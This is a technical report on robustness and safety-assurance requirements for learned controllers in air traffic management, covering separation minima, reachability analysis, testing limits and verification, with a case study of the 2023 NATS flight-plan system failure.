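# Robustness Requirements for Learned Controllers in Air Traffic Management

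## How air traffic is kept apart and where a learned controller would fit

Air traffic management keeps aircraft safely apart and limits the number of flights in any piece of airspace to what the people and equipment there can handle. Air navigation service providers, such as NATS in Britain, do most of this work from the ground. They divide their airspace into sectors, and in each sector a licensed human controller follows the traffic on a radar display and gives pilots instructions they must obey. A learned controller would be software that does part of this job using a rule learned from data or simulated experience, whereas conventional software uses a rule written by engineers.

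### Layers of protection

Several layers of protection keep aircraft from colliding, each working on a shorter timescale than the one before. Flow planners work hours ahead, comparing the number of flights due in each sector with its capacity and holding aircraft on the ground or rerouting them where demand is too high. Human controllers work minutes ahead and are responsible for identifying which two aircraft might meet, which flow planners do not consider.

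If a human controller misses a conflict or resolves it badly, the next layer of protection is short-term conflict alert, a program that projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close or already have. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, says such ground-based safety nets give up to two minutes' warning. They are hard to tune because a program sensitive enough to catch every real conflict will also go off for aircraft that are about to turn away. The problem is worst near airports, where aircraft turn often and the rules let them fly closer together.

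Less than a minute before a possible collision, the aircraft's own airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) takes over. It exchanges signals with the other aircraft's transponder, the radio device that reports identity and altitude. If it detects a collision risk, it issues a resolution advisory, typically an order to climb or descend, which the crew follows even if a controller has just told them to do something else. The only safeguard after ACAS is the pilot seeing the other aircraft and avoiding it.

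These layers are not fully independent, because one missing piece of equipment can disable three of them at once. A risk diagram from the British Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) includes the case of a recreational aircraft that has no radio or transponder and that surveillance radar fails to pick up. The human controller cannot see it, the conflict alert has no track to project, and the on-board system gets no reply to its signals.

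### One conflict from detection to instruction

The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, in the cruising part of a flight away from airports, it is typically 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of these, so separation is lost only when both are breached at once, as SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* (2025) explains. The sideways minimum varies with place and equipment. In the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates and runs air traffic control, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles above. It permits 3 miles at lower altitudes in designated areas close to a radar, provided that the preferred sensor is giving reliable positions. The minimum can therefore change while aircraft are in the air if a sensor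 degrades.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, to illustrate what British trainees learn. BAW123 needs to climb, and AEU666 is in the way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both aircraft fly at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute) on tracks that cross at right angles, with BAW123 60 miles short of the crossing point and AEU666 64 miles short of it.

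Detection starts from the closest point of approach. If $r$ is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and $v$ its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time

$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad \text{at a distance} \quad d = |r + t^* v|.$$

Here the two aircraft would be closest in 7.75 minutes, when they would be 2.8 miles apart, well inside the 5-mile minimum. Whether they lose separation depends on BAW123's altitude at that moment, and its rate of climb depends on its weight, the wind and how the crew flies it. The human controller cannot be sure of that altitude nearly eight minutes ahead, and so treats the pair as a conflict.

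The human controller has two standard ways to resolve the conflict. The first is to clear BAW123 to climb only to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666, which secures vertical separation at once but leaves BAW123 below its intended level and needing another instruction later. The second is to turn AEU666 so that it passes behind BAW123, which can then climb without stopping. If AEU666 reached the crossing 23 seconds later than planned, on the same track, the closest distance would increase to 5 miles, and a real turn would add a margin to that. The human controller gives the instruction by radio, listens for the pilot to read it back, and then checks on the display that the aircraft complies. The solution must also meet the level and place at which the neighbouring sector has agreed to receive each aircraft.

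According to Carvell and colleagues, trainees are taught a technique that aims to leave aircraft separated even if no further instruction comes, which is stricter than just avoiding losses of separation. A controller could clear BAW123 all the way up, planning to stop the climb in time, and this might work every time. An examiner would still mark it down, because a blocked radio frequency would turn it into an emergency. A score that counts only losses of separation would not include this fault.

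### How safe it has to be

A target level of safety is the highest accident rate, usually per flight hour, that a system may contribute. The best-known European figure comes from *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), usually known as ESARR 4, published by EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe. ESARR 4 set the maximum tolerable probability of air traffic management directly contributing to a commercial aircraft accident at 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or one accident in about 65 million flight hours. Air traffic management contributes directly if at least one air traffic management event was in the causal chain and the accident would not have happened without it. The figure covers collisions on the ground and flights into terrain as well as mid-air collisions.

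EUROCONTROL also gave the limit as 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight. Its centre at Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). Even if the full limit for each of those flights applied inside Maastricht's airspace, it would permit one accident in roughly 24 years. The limit covers air traffic management as a whole, nationally and across Europe, so only part of it would apply to a learned controller. Setting a limit for one component requires dividing the total among all of them, and ESARR 4 did not specify how to do so. It also set no limits for the four less severe classes of event, which include serious incidents where separation falls below half the minimum and nobody is fully in control.

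The number in ESARR 4 is no longer the legal test for a new system. The European Union put ESARR 4 into law through Regulation 1035/2011, which Regulation 2017/373 replaced in January 2020, according to SKYbrary's *ESARR4* (2022). *Quick Brief* (Seychell, 2018), a summary for practitioners, explains that providers no longer have to set safety objectives, which are the maximum frequencies allowed for each hazard. They now set safety criteria for the change they are making, and they may draw up their own severity scale. The French civil aviation technical service, STAC, describes the principle behind the criteria as "as safe as before". A European provider that wanted to introduce a learned controller would therefore have to argue in a documented safety case that the sector is at least as safe with it as without it. States still derive their national targets from the older figure, according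 to SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels*, and it remains a fair indication of the order of magnitude involved.

Such low limits make sense because an airliner cannot pull over as a car can, and at 8 miles a minute it covers the whole separation minimum in under 40 seconds. No action is safe by default either. Holding BAW123 down may put it level with a third aircraft, and turning AEU666 may send it towards a fourth, so each instruction has to be checked against the future paths of all other aircraft. Copies of one program will also make the same mistake in the same minute when given similar traffic, which human controllers in neighbouring sectors rarely do. Such an error could affect many flights, since Maastricht alone handles about 5,600 a day in summer.

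### What a learned controller is

Three terms describe any such system. The observation is what the software receives at each moment, such as the position, altitude, speed, heading and planned route of every aircraft in the sector. The action is its response, which can be to assign one aircraft a heading, level or speed, or to change nothing. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps an observation $o$ to an action $a = \pi(o)$, or to a probability for each possible action. Conventional software also has a policy, but a learned controller acquires its policy through training.

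Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. The software controls simulated traffic over and over, and after each step it receives a reward $r_t$, a number that the designers have chosen: a large penalty for a loss of separation, say, and small ones for delay and for each instruction issued. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

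where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The method needs no examples of good control. It does need a simulator, and the policy gets no practice in situations that the simulator never generates. An alternative is to train on records of what human controllers did, so that the software imitates them.

The policy is often a neural network, which is a chain of simple calculations called layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds constants $b$, and passes the result through a simple function, often $\max(0, Wx + b)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be thousands or many millions. Networks can represent complicated rules compactly, but an engineer who reads the weights learns little about how the network will respond to unfamiliar traffic. Reinforcement learning can be used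 without a neural network, for example to fill in a lookup table, and a network can be trained by imitation instead.

### What is automated today

In tactical control, which looks minutes ahead, people still make the decisions. Carvell and colleagues, many of whom work at NATS, state that no system in operation automates the human controller's decisions. Tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts but generally do not propose a remedy. The closest to an exception is the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, which Maastricht introduced in 2024. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) explain in *Solution space path planning* that displays of this type show which headings and speeds would lead into a conflict and which are free, and leave the choice to the human controller. They think learning-based methods are still far from operational use, and attribute this to difficulties with trust and certification.

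Researchers at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, tested a digital assistant for resolving conflicts in real-time simulation. Eight en-route controllers with more than ten years' experience each took part, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. They worked with conflict detection alone, with detection plus advice from a system trained on real human decisions, and with detection plus advice from a system based on expert judgement. The organisers said it was too early to give results. European providers in general still appear to be at the stage of prototypes and simulation, judging by NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026), an account of a June 2026 meeting of their joint working group on automation.

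The most ambitious European project for tactical control is ARGOS, under development at Maastricht. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system would find conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones to the human controller and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. Carvell and colleagues reported in January 2026 that it was still a prototype and not in operation.

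*Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, a 2023 slide deck by Maastricht's head of development, Hendrickx, gives the reasoning behind the design. Maastricht chose to automate basic traffic fully and then widen the range of situations that count as basic. It rejected handing over functions gradually in all traffic because that would lead through a stage at which people merely monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions. The chosen approach depends on defining basic traffic correctly and recognising when traffic is no longer basic.

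ARGOS must also keep a margin that grows as prediction becomes less certain, from 5 miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. For the crossing of BAW123 and AEU666, the 8-mile requirement would increase the necessary delay from 23 seconds to about 55. After sending an instruction by data link, the system would check what the aircraft reports back against that instruction.

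ARGOS, though, chooses solutions using heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb, so it is not a learned controller. Hendrickx does list trained models, but these predict speeds and rates of climb from inputs such as aircraft type, airline and temperature. An error in one of these predictions could still cause a human-readable rule to produce a bad instruction.

Most evidence about automated decisions that crews act on at once comes from the last layer, collision avoidance on board the aircraft. It has been in service for decades and is the best-studied automated decision in the airspace, partly because the problem is small, usually involving two aircraft, a handful of possible advisories and less than a minute. Researchers can therefore simulate millions of encounters and prove some properties of them. The main example is ACAS X, a computer-optimised collision avoidance logic checked by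 both simulation and proof.

The evidence does not apply directly to en-route control because researchers score collision avoidance by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The en-route separation minimum is 5 nautical miles, or about 30,000 feet, which is some sixty times the horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision. A system could therefore prevent every near mid-air collision and still allow frequent losses of separation.

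## What robustness means for a learned controller and how much testing can show

A learned controller is robust if it keeps aircraft apart when conditions differ from those in its training. A radar may report a speed slightly wrong, a pilot may turn late, a storm may close half the sector, or a data feed may stop. A controller can cope with one of these and fail at another, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies what may vary, by how much, and what must stay true.

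### Small errors in the input

The narrowest requirement, local robustness, concerns a single decision. In its usual form, every input $x'$ within a small stated distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x$ must lead to the same action:

$$\pi(x') = \pi(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) gives each measured quantity its own tolerance. An engineer might allow 10 knots of error in speed, a tenth of a mile in position and none in the assigned level.

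A crossing shows how much a small error can matter. Two aircraft fly level at the same altitude and at 480 knots, one eastbound and one northbound. The eastbound aircraft is 80 miles from the point where their tracks cross and the northbound one 88.5 miles. By the formula for the closest point of approach, they will pass 6.0 miles apart in about ten and a half minutes, so no instruction seems necessary. If the eastbound aircraft is really flying at 470 knots, the distance becomes

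$$d = \frac{|80 \times 480 - 88.5 \times 470|}{\sqrt{470^2 + 480^2}} \approx 4.8 \text{ miles},$$

and the two lose separation. An error of about 8 knots, less than 2 per cent, is enough to bring them down to the 5-mile minimum.

"Same action under small changes" is the wrong test here. A learned controller that leaves both aircraft alone whether it reads 470 or 480 knots passes the test and loses separation. One that turns an aircraft at 470 and does nothing at 480 fails the test, although with accurate readings it would be right both times. A better requirement uses the set $A(x)$ of actions that are acceptable when the true situation is $x$:

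$$\pi(x') \in A(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

With a tolerance of 10 knots, a true speed of 470 knots can appear as 480, so the learned controller must also act on a reading of 480. In effect, it must treat a predicted 6-mile crossing as a conflict. The growing margin in ARGOS has the same result.

Everett points out that flagging a decision as fragile does little to help a system that must act at every step. He proposes comparing the available actions by their worst outcome over all the true situations consistent with the reading, and choosing the one whose worst outcome is best. In the crossing, doing nothing has a worst case of 4.8 miles, and a modest turn has a better one.

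### From one decision to a sequence

The same-action test can also be too strict. Suppose two aircraft at the same level are 30 miles apart and flying straight towards each other, each at 480 knots. If one of them turns 30 degrees to either side, they pass 7.8 miles apart ($30 \times \sin 15°$), ignoring the time the turn takes. A policy that turns the aircraft left on one radar reading and right on a slightly different one fails the test, even though both turns are safe.

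But if flickering readings make the policy keep switching between left and right turns, the aircraft weaves about its original heading while the gap closes at 16 miles a minute. After a minute the two aircraft are 14 miles apart, and the same 30-degree turn now gives only 3.6 miles of separation. For about the first 40 seconds, each instruction would have worked if the aircraft had kept to it, so a check of single decisions would have found nothing wrong.

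De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw produced this failure in simulation in *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022). They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy that steers a vehicle past an obstacle to a target behind it. The policy passed the obstacle on whichever side of the centre line the vehicle was already on. They added measurement noise of up to 0.1 on a course 3 units wide. Vehicles that started 0.15 either side of the line got past, but the one that started on the line drove into the obstacle. They note that arbitrarily small noise can have this effect.

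Their remedy is hysteresis, which makes the current choice persist. They train one policy for passing left and one for passing right, let each operate some way beyond the centre line, and switch only when the vehicle leaves the current policy's region. If the overlap between the regions is wider than the noise, noise alone cannot keep reversing the choice. With an overlap of at least 0.11, the vehicle cleared the obstacle from all five starting points they tried. Noise larger than the designers assumed would bring the problem back.

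The requirement that rules out such failures concerns the closed loop, meaning the learned controller together with the aircraft it affects, followed over time. Let $f$ give the next traffic state from the current state $x$, the action and a disturbance $w$, such as a gust or a slow pilot, and let $\nu$ be the measurement error. Starting from a set of states $\mathcal{R}_0$, the reachable sets are

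$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x+\nu), w) : x \in \mathcal{R}_t,\ \nu \in N,\ w \in W \,\},$$

where $N$ and $W$ contain all the errors and disturbances the designers allow. The system is safe over a period $T$ if

$$\mathcal{R}_t \cap U = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } t \le T,$$

where $U$ is the set of states in which any two aircraft have lost separation. In the head-on encounter, a flickering policy fails because one allowed sequence of radar errors leads into $U$, even if most sequences do not.

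Simulated runs can miss reachable states, as Everett notes, and computing the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard, so the common compromise is to compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If the larger set stays clear of $U$, so does the true one; if it touches $U$, the result is inconclusive. Everett compared methods on a toy problem in which a network of ten units controls the acceleration of a point moving along a line. Analysing the network and the motion separately gave a set some 650,000 times the area covered by simulated runs, because this method allows for the network's most extreme output in every state and the excess compounds at each step. Analysing them together, and splitting the starting set into 16 pieces, reduced the factor to 35 and took about a quarter of a second.

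### Rare traffic and rare weather

Someone has to decide which starting states and disturbances go into those sets. The operational design domain does this in writing. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, split it into a list of parameters with their ranges, which gives a space $X$, and relations $R_1, \dots, R_r$ that say which combinations belong. The domain is

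$$D = \{\, x \in X : R_1(x), \dots, R_r(x) \text{ all hold} \,\},$$

and the requirement is that the closed loop stays safe from every $x \in D$, under every disturbance that the domain allows.

Because of the word "every", a good average is not enough to meet this requirement. Suppose a learned controller fails whenever storms and peak traffic coincide, because pilots ask to leave their routes just when there is least room for them. If that happens in one hour in a thousand, the system still succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Storms and peak traffic may each be well inside their ranges and common in the training data, even though the data hardly ever includes both at once.

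The relations are the hard part to write. Ranges alone would admit a heavily loaded airliner climbing at 3,000 feet a minute near its ceiling, which cannot happen, and effort spent on such cases is wasted. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, consider some relations almost impossible to state in advance, especially those that depend on the weather. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition $i$ contributes a score $\alpha_i(x)$ that fades with distance from it, and the scores combine as

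$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

A new condition counts as inside if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a set threshold. This method can exclude gaps in the recorded data that a single convex boundary around all the data would include.

The drawback is that rare weather, such as a storm pattern that last occurred before the records began, falls outside the domain even if the learned controller could handle it well. Aircraft will still be flying through the sector when the weather leaves the domain, so the system must recognise the change early enough for a person or another system to take over.

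### Losing data or equipment

Graceful degradation means that a fault reduces what the system can do without making the traffic unsafe. To state it exactly, take a list $F$ of faults, such as a lost radar, a frozen track or a blocked radio frequency. For each fault $\varphi$, let $S_\varphi$ be the traffic states from which the fallback, whether a human controller or a simpler program, can keep aircraft apart using the equipment that remains. Let $\tau$ be the time needed to notice the fault and hand over. Then for every fault in $F$, and every state $x$ the system can be in when the fault strikes,

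$$\mathcal{R}^{\varphi}_s(x) \cap U = \varnothing \ \text{ for } 0 \le s \le \tau, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\varphi}_\tau(x) \subseteq S_\varphi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}^{\varphi}_s(x)$ is the set of states reachable from $x$ in the $s$ minutes after the fault.

This restricts what a learned controller may do even while everything works. Where the American minimum is 3 miles, two aircraft at the same level may legally be 3.5 miles apart. If a sensor fault raises the minimum to 5 miles, they are immediately in breach. A policy trained to use every permitted mile would have many pairs this close when the fault occurred. Likewise, a radio failure defeats any plan that needs a later instruction, so examiners mark British trainees down for relying on one. A policy will learn this caution only if the simulator includes such failures or the reward penalises plans that are vulnerable to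 them.

### How many hours of testing would be enough

Testing means running the system on selected cases and observing what happens. Suppose accidents occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

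Lowering this bound to the target level of safety in ESARR 4, 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, takes about 190 million flight hours without an accident. A sector that holds 15 aircraft day and night accumulates 131,400 flight hours a year, so the test would last roughly 1,500 years. One accident during the test would raise the requirement to about 306 million hours. If the learned controller is allowed only a tenth of the target rate, each figure grows tenfold. The calculation also understates the testing needed because it treats the flight hours as independent, whereas 15 aircraft in one sector present the software with a single traffic picture.

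A provider also cannot collect these hours in service, because EUROCONTROL's ESARR 4 required providers to verify the safety objectives before implementing a change. But it accepted a mixture of statistical evidence and qualitative argument, such as good working processes and professional judgement.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued at NASA that measuring such reliability by testing is impractical. For a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for a single failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten that to 114 years. They also considered fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They calculated that one experimental program, whose failure rate fell steadily with each repair, would need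 23 repairs to reach the goal. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take some 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

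$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. The researchers add that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failure restores confidence. The difficulty is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure can change how it responds to situations it used to handle well. Hours flown by the old version are then weak evidence about the new one.

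### Ways to need fewer hours

Simulation can supply the hours much faster than real traffic. A thousand simulated sectors of 15 aircraft, each running at a hundred times real speed, would produce 190 million flight hours in under six days. Butler and Finelli had allowed for such accelerated testing. In their example, a system that receives one input a day would need only 16 months of testing at a tenth of a second per test. They did not think acceleration helped with flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. A sector's radar picture changes only every few seconds, so air traffic control is a better candidate for accelerated testing.

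Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They argued that the doubt then shifts to the software that runs the tests and to the check that decides whether an outcome was a failure. The simulator must also generate the right situations at the right frequencies. If it leaves out a kind of accident that happens once in 10 million flight hours, the true accident rate is at least six times the ESARR 4 limit, however many accident-free hours the simulator records.

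Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a situation and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose a certain pilot error occurs in one flight hour in 100,000, and the simulation includes it in half of 20,000 simulated hours. Each failure then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and ten failures give an estimated rate of

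$$\frac{10 \times 2 \times 10^{-5}}{20{,}000} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}.$$

Direct simulation would need about 100 million hours to produce one such failure. The method assumes that $p(x)$ is accurate. If the pilot error is ten times as common as $p(x)$ implies, so is the accident. The method also assumes that $q$ covers every important way of failing, because a situation nobody thought to include adds nothing to the estimate. Researchers have applied stress testing, a guided search for failures, to ACAS X. It helps find such situations but does not by itself measure how often they occur.

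Prior evidence may also substitute for hours of testing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian model, a prior belief can be equivalent to $b$ hours of operation without failure, so the bound after $n$ failure-free test hours becomes $3/(b+n)$. To cut the test from 190 million hours to 1 million, the developer must justify a prior equivalent to 189 million hours. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded $k$ times out of $k$, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is $(k+1)/(k+2)$. After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims,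 and the regulators' plight*, remarked that expensive analyses claiming such low accident rates are "so often wrong".

Layered protection does the most to make the required amount of testing feasible. If a learned controller makes dangerous errors at a rate $\lambda$, and the human controller, the conflict alert and the airborne system together miss a fraction $m$ of them, the accident rate is $\lambda m$. If $m$ is one in a thousand, $\lambda$ can be as high as 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing that $\lambda$ is no higher than this takes about 190,000 flight hours, or a year and a half in the 15-aircraft sector. British nuclear guidance took a similar approach. According to Littlewood and Strigini, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and so were to rely on separate protection as well.

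The weak point is $m$, which has to be the fraction missed in situations where the learned controller has already failed. For an aircraft with no transponder, which several layers can miss at once, $m$ may be close to one. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Measuring very low values of $m$ directly would need the same impossible number of hours, so the case for a low $m$ has to rest on how the layers work and what equipment they share.

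### What a proof adds

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a stated property holds for every case in a stated set. Rare cases are no harder for it to cover than common ones, as long as they are in the set. The crossing gives a small example. If the eastbound aircraft flies at $s$ knots, the closest distance for speeds near 480 is

$$d(s) = \frac{88.5\,s - 38{,}400}{\sqrt{s^2 + 480^2}}.$$

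This rises steadily as $s$ increases and is just over 5 miles at 472 knots, so the aircraft stay at least 5 miles apart at every speed from 472 to 490 knots. Tests at 472, 480 and 490 knots alone could not show this, because they would not rule out a dip at the speeds in between.

A neural network does not have such a convenient shape. Exact answers are possible in principle for networks built from the function $\max(0, \cdot)$, but Everett notes that computing them often takes too long, even for networks of reasonable size. Most methods instead compute guaranteed bounds, so they may fail to prove a true property.

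The value of the proof depends on the property, the model and the input set. The property here is 5 miles of separation between these two aircraft, which does not cover a third aircraft or the level at which the next sector expects them. The model assumes straight tracks and constant speeds, so the proof does not apply if a pilot turns early. The input set includes eastbound speeds only from 472 to 490 knots, so the proof is not contradicted when the eastbound aircraft loses separation at 470. A proof can also contain an error. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce that risk greatly, but thought the gap between model and reality would remain. In their 2011 review, they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

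They also suggested quantifying the gap cautiously by assuming that the system fails whenever one of the proof's assumptions does. If speeds, tracks or radar errors fall outside the proven set once in 10,000 flight hours, the proof alone supports a failure rate no better than 10⁻⁴ per hour, far worse than 1.55 × 10⁻⁸. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that breaches are at least that rare takes about 30,000 flight hours without one. For assumptions about radar errors and how aircraft fly, a provider can take those hours from its existing traffic records before the learned controller issues any instructions.

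## Two failures of conventional air traffic software: Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Air traffic control already depends on software, and failures of that software show what a learned controller would have to withstand. On 28 August 2023 a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of civil flight plans in Britain. On 13 November 2026 a flood of data on a telecommunications network halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours. Both systems were conventional software, not learned controllers, and supplied information that human controllers need to decide how to keep aircraft apart.

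### How one flight plan stopped the British system

Before each flight, the airline files a plan that lists the route as a series of named points, or waypoints. EUROCONTROL converts the plan to a standard European format, adds waypoints to fill in the route, and sends it to the countries along the way. In Britain, a program called FPRSA-R, at NATS's centre in Swanwick, extracts the British part of the route and passes it to an older system, NAS, which presents it to human controllers. NATS brought FPRSA-R into service in September 2018. By August 2023 it had processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay.

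At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied with international rules, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). FPRSA-R first found the waypoint where the flight would enter British airspace, APSOV. It then searched for the exit point, which had to appear in both the airline's original plan and EUROCONTROL's expanded version. It rejected the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because EUROCONTROL had added them.

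The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. EUROCONTROL had added Deauville too, but the letters DVL did appear in the airline's plan because the aircraft was due to pass Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. FPRSA-R accepted the match, so the point it used as the exit from British airspace came long before the entry point in the flight plan.

FPRSA-R treated this as impossible, raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data would reach a human controller. A second copy of the program took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

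Duplicate codes were a familiar problem, since more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share one. NATS found that this failure needed six conditions at once:

- The route contains two waypoints with the same code.
- Both are outside British airspace, one before it and one after.
- The later one is close to the exit point.
- The earlier one is in the airline's own plan.
- The later one is not in that plan.
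- The true exit point is not in that plan either.

If any of the six conditions had been absent, the plan would have gone through. Fairly common conditions can combine to cause a very rare failure. For example, six independent conditions that each hold for one plan in 16 would coincide about once in 17 million plans.

### What 15 million successes had shown

FPRSA-R had processed 15 million flight plans without a failure. By the $3/n$ rule, that record shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below one in 5 million plans. The system handled about 3 million plans a year, so its record was compatible with a stoppage every 20 months on average.

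Even that overstates the evidence, because the software had changed. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have handled the Los Angeles plan. A separate check would have detected the invalid result and sent the plan to a person while the program continued processing the others. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, substantially rewrote the software in 2021 for a change in the airspace controlled from Prestwick, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it had no reason to test for it in the new version. Millions of the successful plans had therefore gone through the earlier version, which had the check.

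NATS's design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but Comsoft missed this when writing the code. The formal tests used large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans, but none contained the combination that caused the failure. NATS argued that nobody can test every combination, and recommended only that it continue to apply its existing design methods. The panel said that because NATS had identified the requirement and given it to Comsoft, both should have checked that the code met it. It recommended that NATS review its software assurance process. The panel has the better argument, because testers can check a written rule about duplicate waypoints without foreseeing the particular flight plan that would trigger the failure.

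### Why the backup failed too

The backup's main purpose, according to NATS and Comsoft, was to protect against hardware faults, so it had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room. But it ran the same software, so a plan that stopped the first copy would also stop the second. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. The fraction of failures that the next layer misses, $m$, may be close to zero for a power cut in one equipment room, but it was one for the Los Angeles plan.

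Restarting did not help either. The messaging system that feeds FPRSA-R keeps each plan in its queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan. FPRSA-R never confirmed this one, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue, and FPRSA-R stopped again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineers had paused new messages but did not realise that the plan was waiting in a different queue. An engineer who knew the system better took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart, which also failed. NATS called Comsoft after more than four hours. Within about half an hour, Comsoft's engineers had worked out how to isolate the plan, although nobody yet understood why it caused the error.

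The panel questioned NATS at length about why the backup did not run different software from the main system. NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but cited the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second flight plan processor. Neither NATS nor Comsoft knew of any provider that had one. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain which systems have backups that run different software. A second program might well have helped here, because the specification was right and the error was in the code. It would have helped less against an error in the specification, since both programs would have followed it.

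Another, simpler remedy would have been to avoid giving the backup a flight plan that had just stopped the primary system. Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this.

### Stopping safely and working by hand

FPRSA-R could stop without immediate danger because NAS always holds the next four hours of flight data. That data becomes less accurate as flights change their routes, speeds and levels, so staff had to update it by hand. Swanwick had seven terminals for this and enough trained staff to correct the few plans FPRSA-R normally rejects. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, whereas the automatic system processes 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air.

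NATS and EUROCONTROL then reduced traffic to match. They limited flights across British airspace to 360 an hour (about three quarters of expected demand) from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. These limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, so flights from farther away and aircraft already airborne kept arriving. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03.

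NATS examined radar data, safety reports and records from its safety nets, and found no safety event resulting from the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of them through cancellations and 95,000 through delays of over three hours. The panel put the total cost, which fell on travellers and airlines, at £75 million to £100 million.

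Britain's air traffic system as a whole degraded gracefully, losing capacity without becoming unsafe. FPRSA-R did not, since one plan out of millions removed over 90 per cent of the capacity to process plans. NATS defended the decision to stop, telling the panel that the program could not determine whether one plan or many were corrupt, and that the error prevented it from completing the checks that would have released the plan for manual handling. The panel still thought the design should have set the plan aside and continued. NATS later discovered that the 2018 version would have done so, which weakens its defence considerably.

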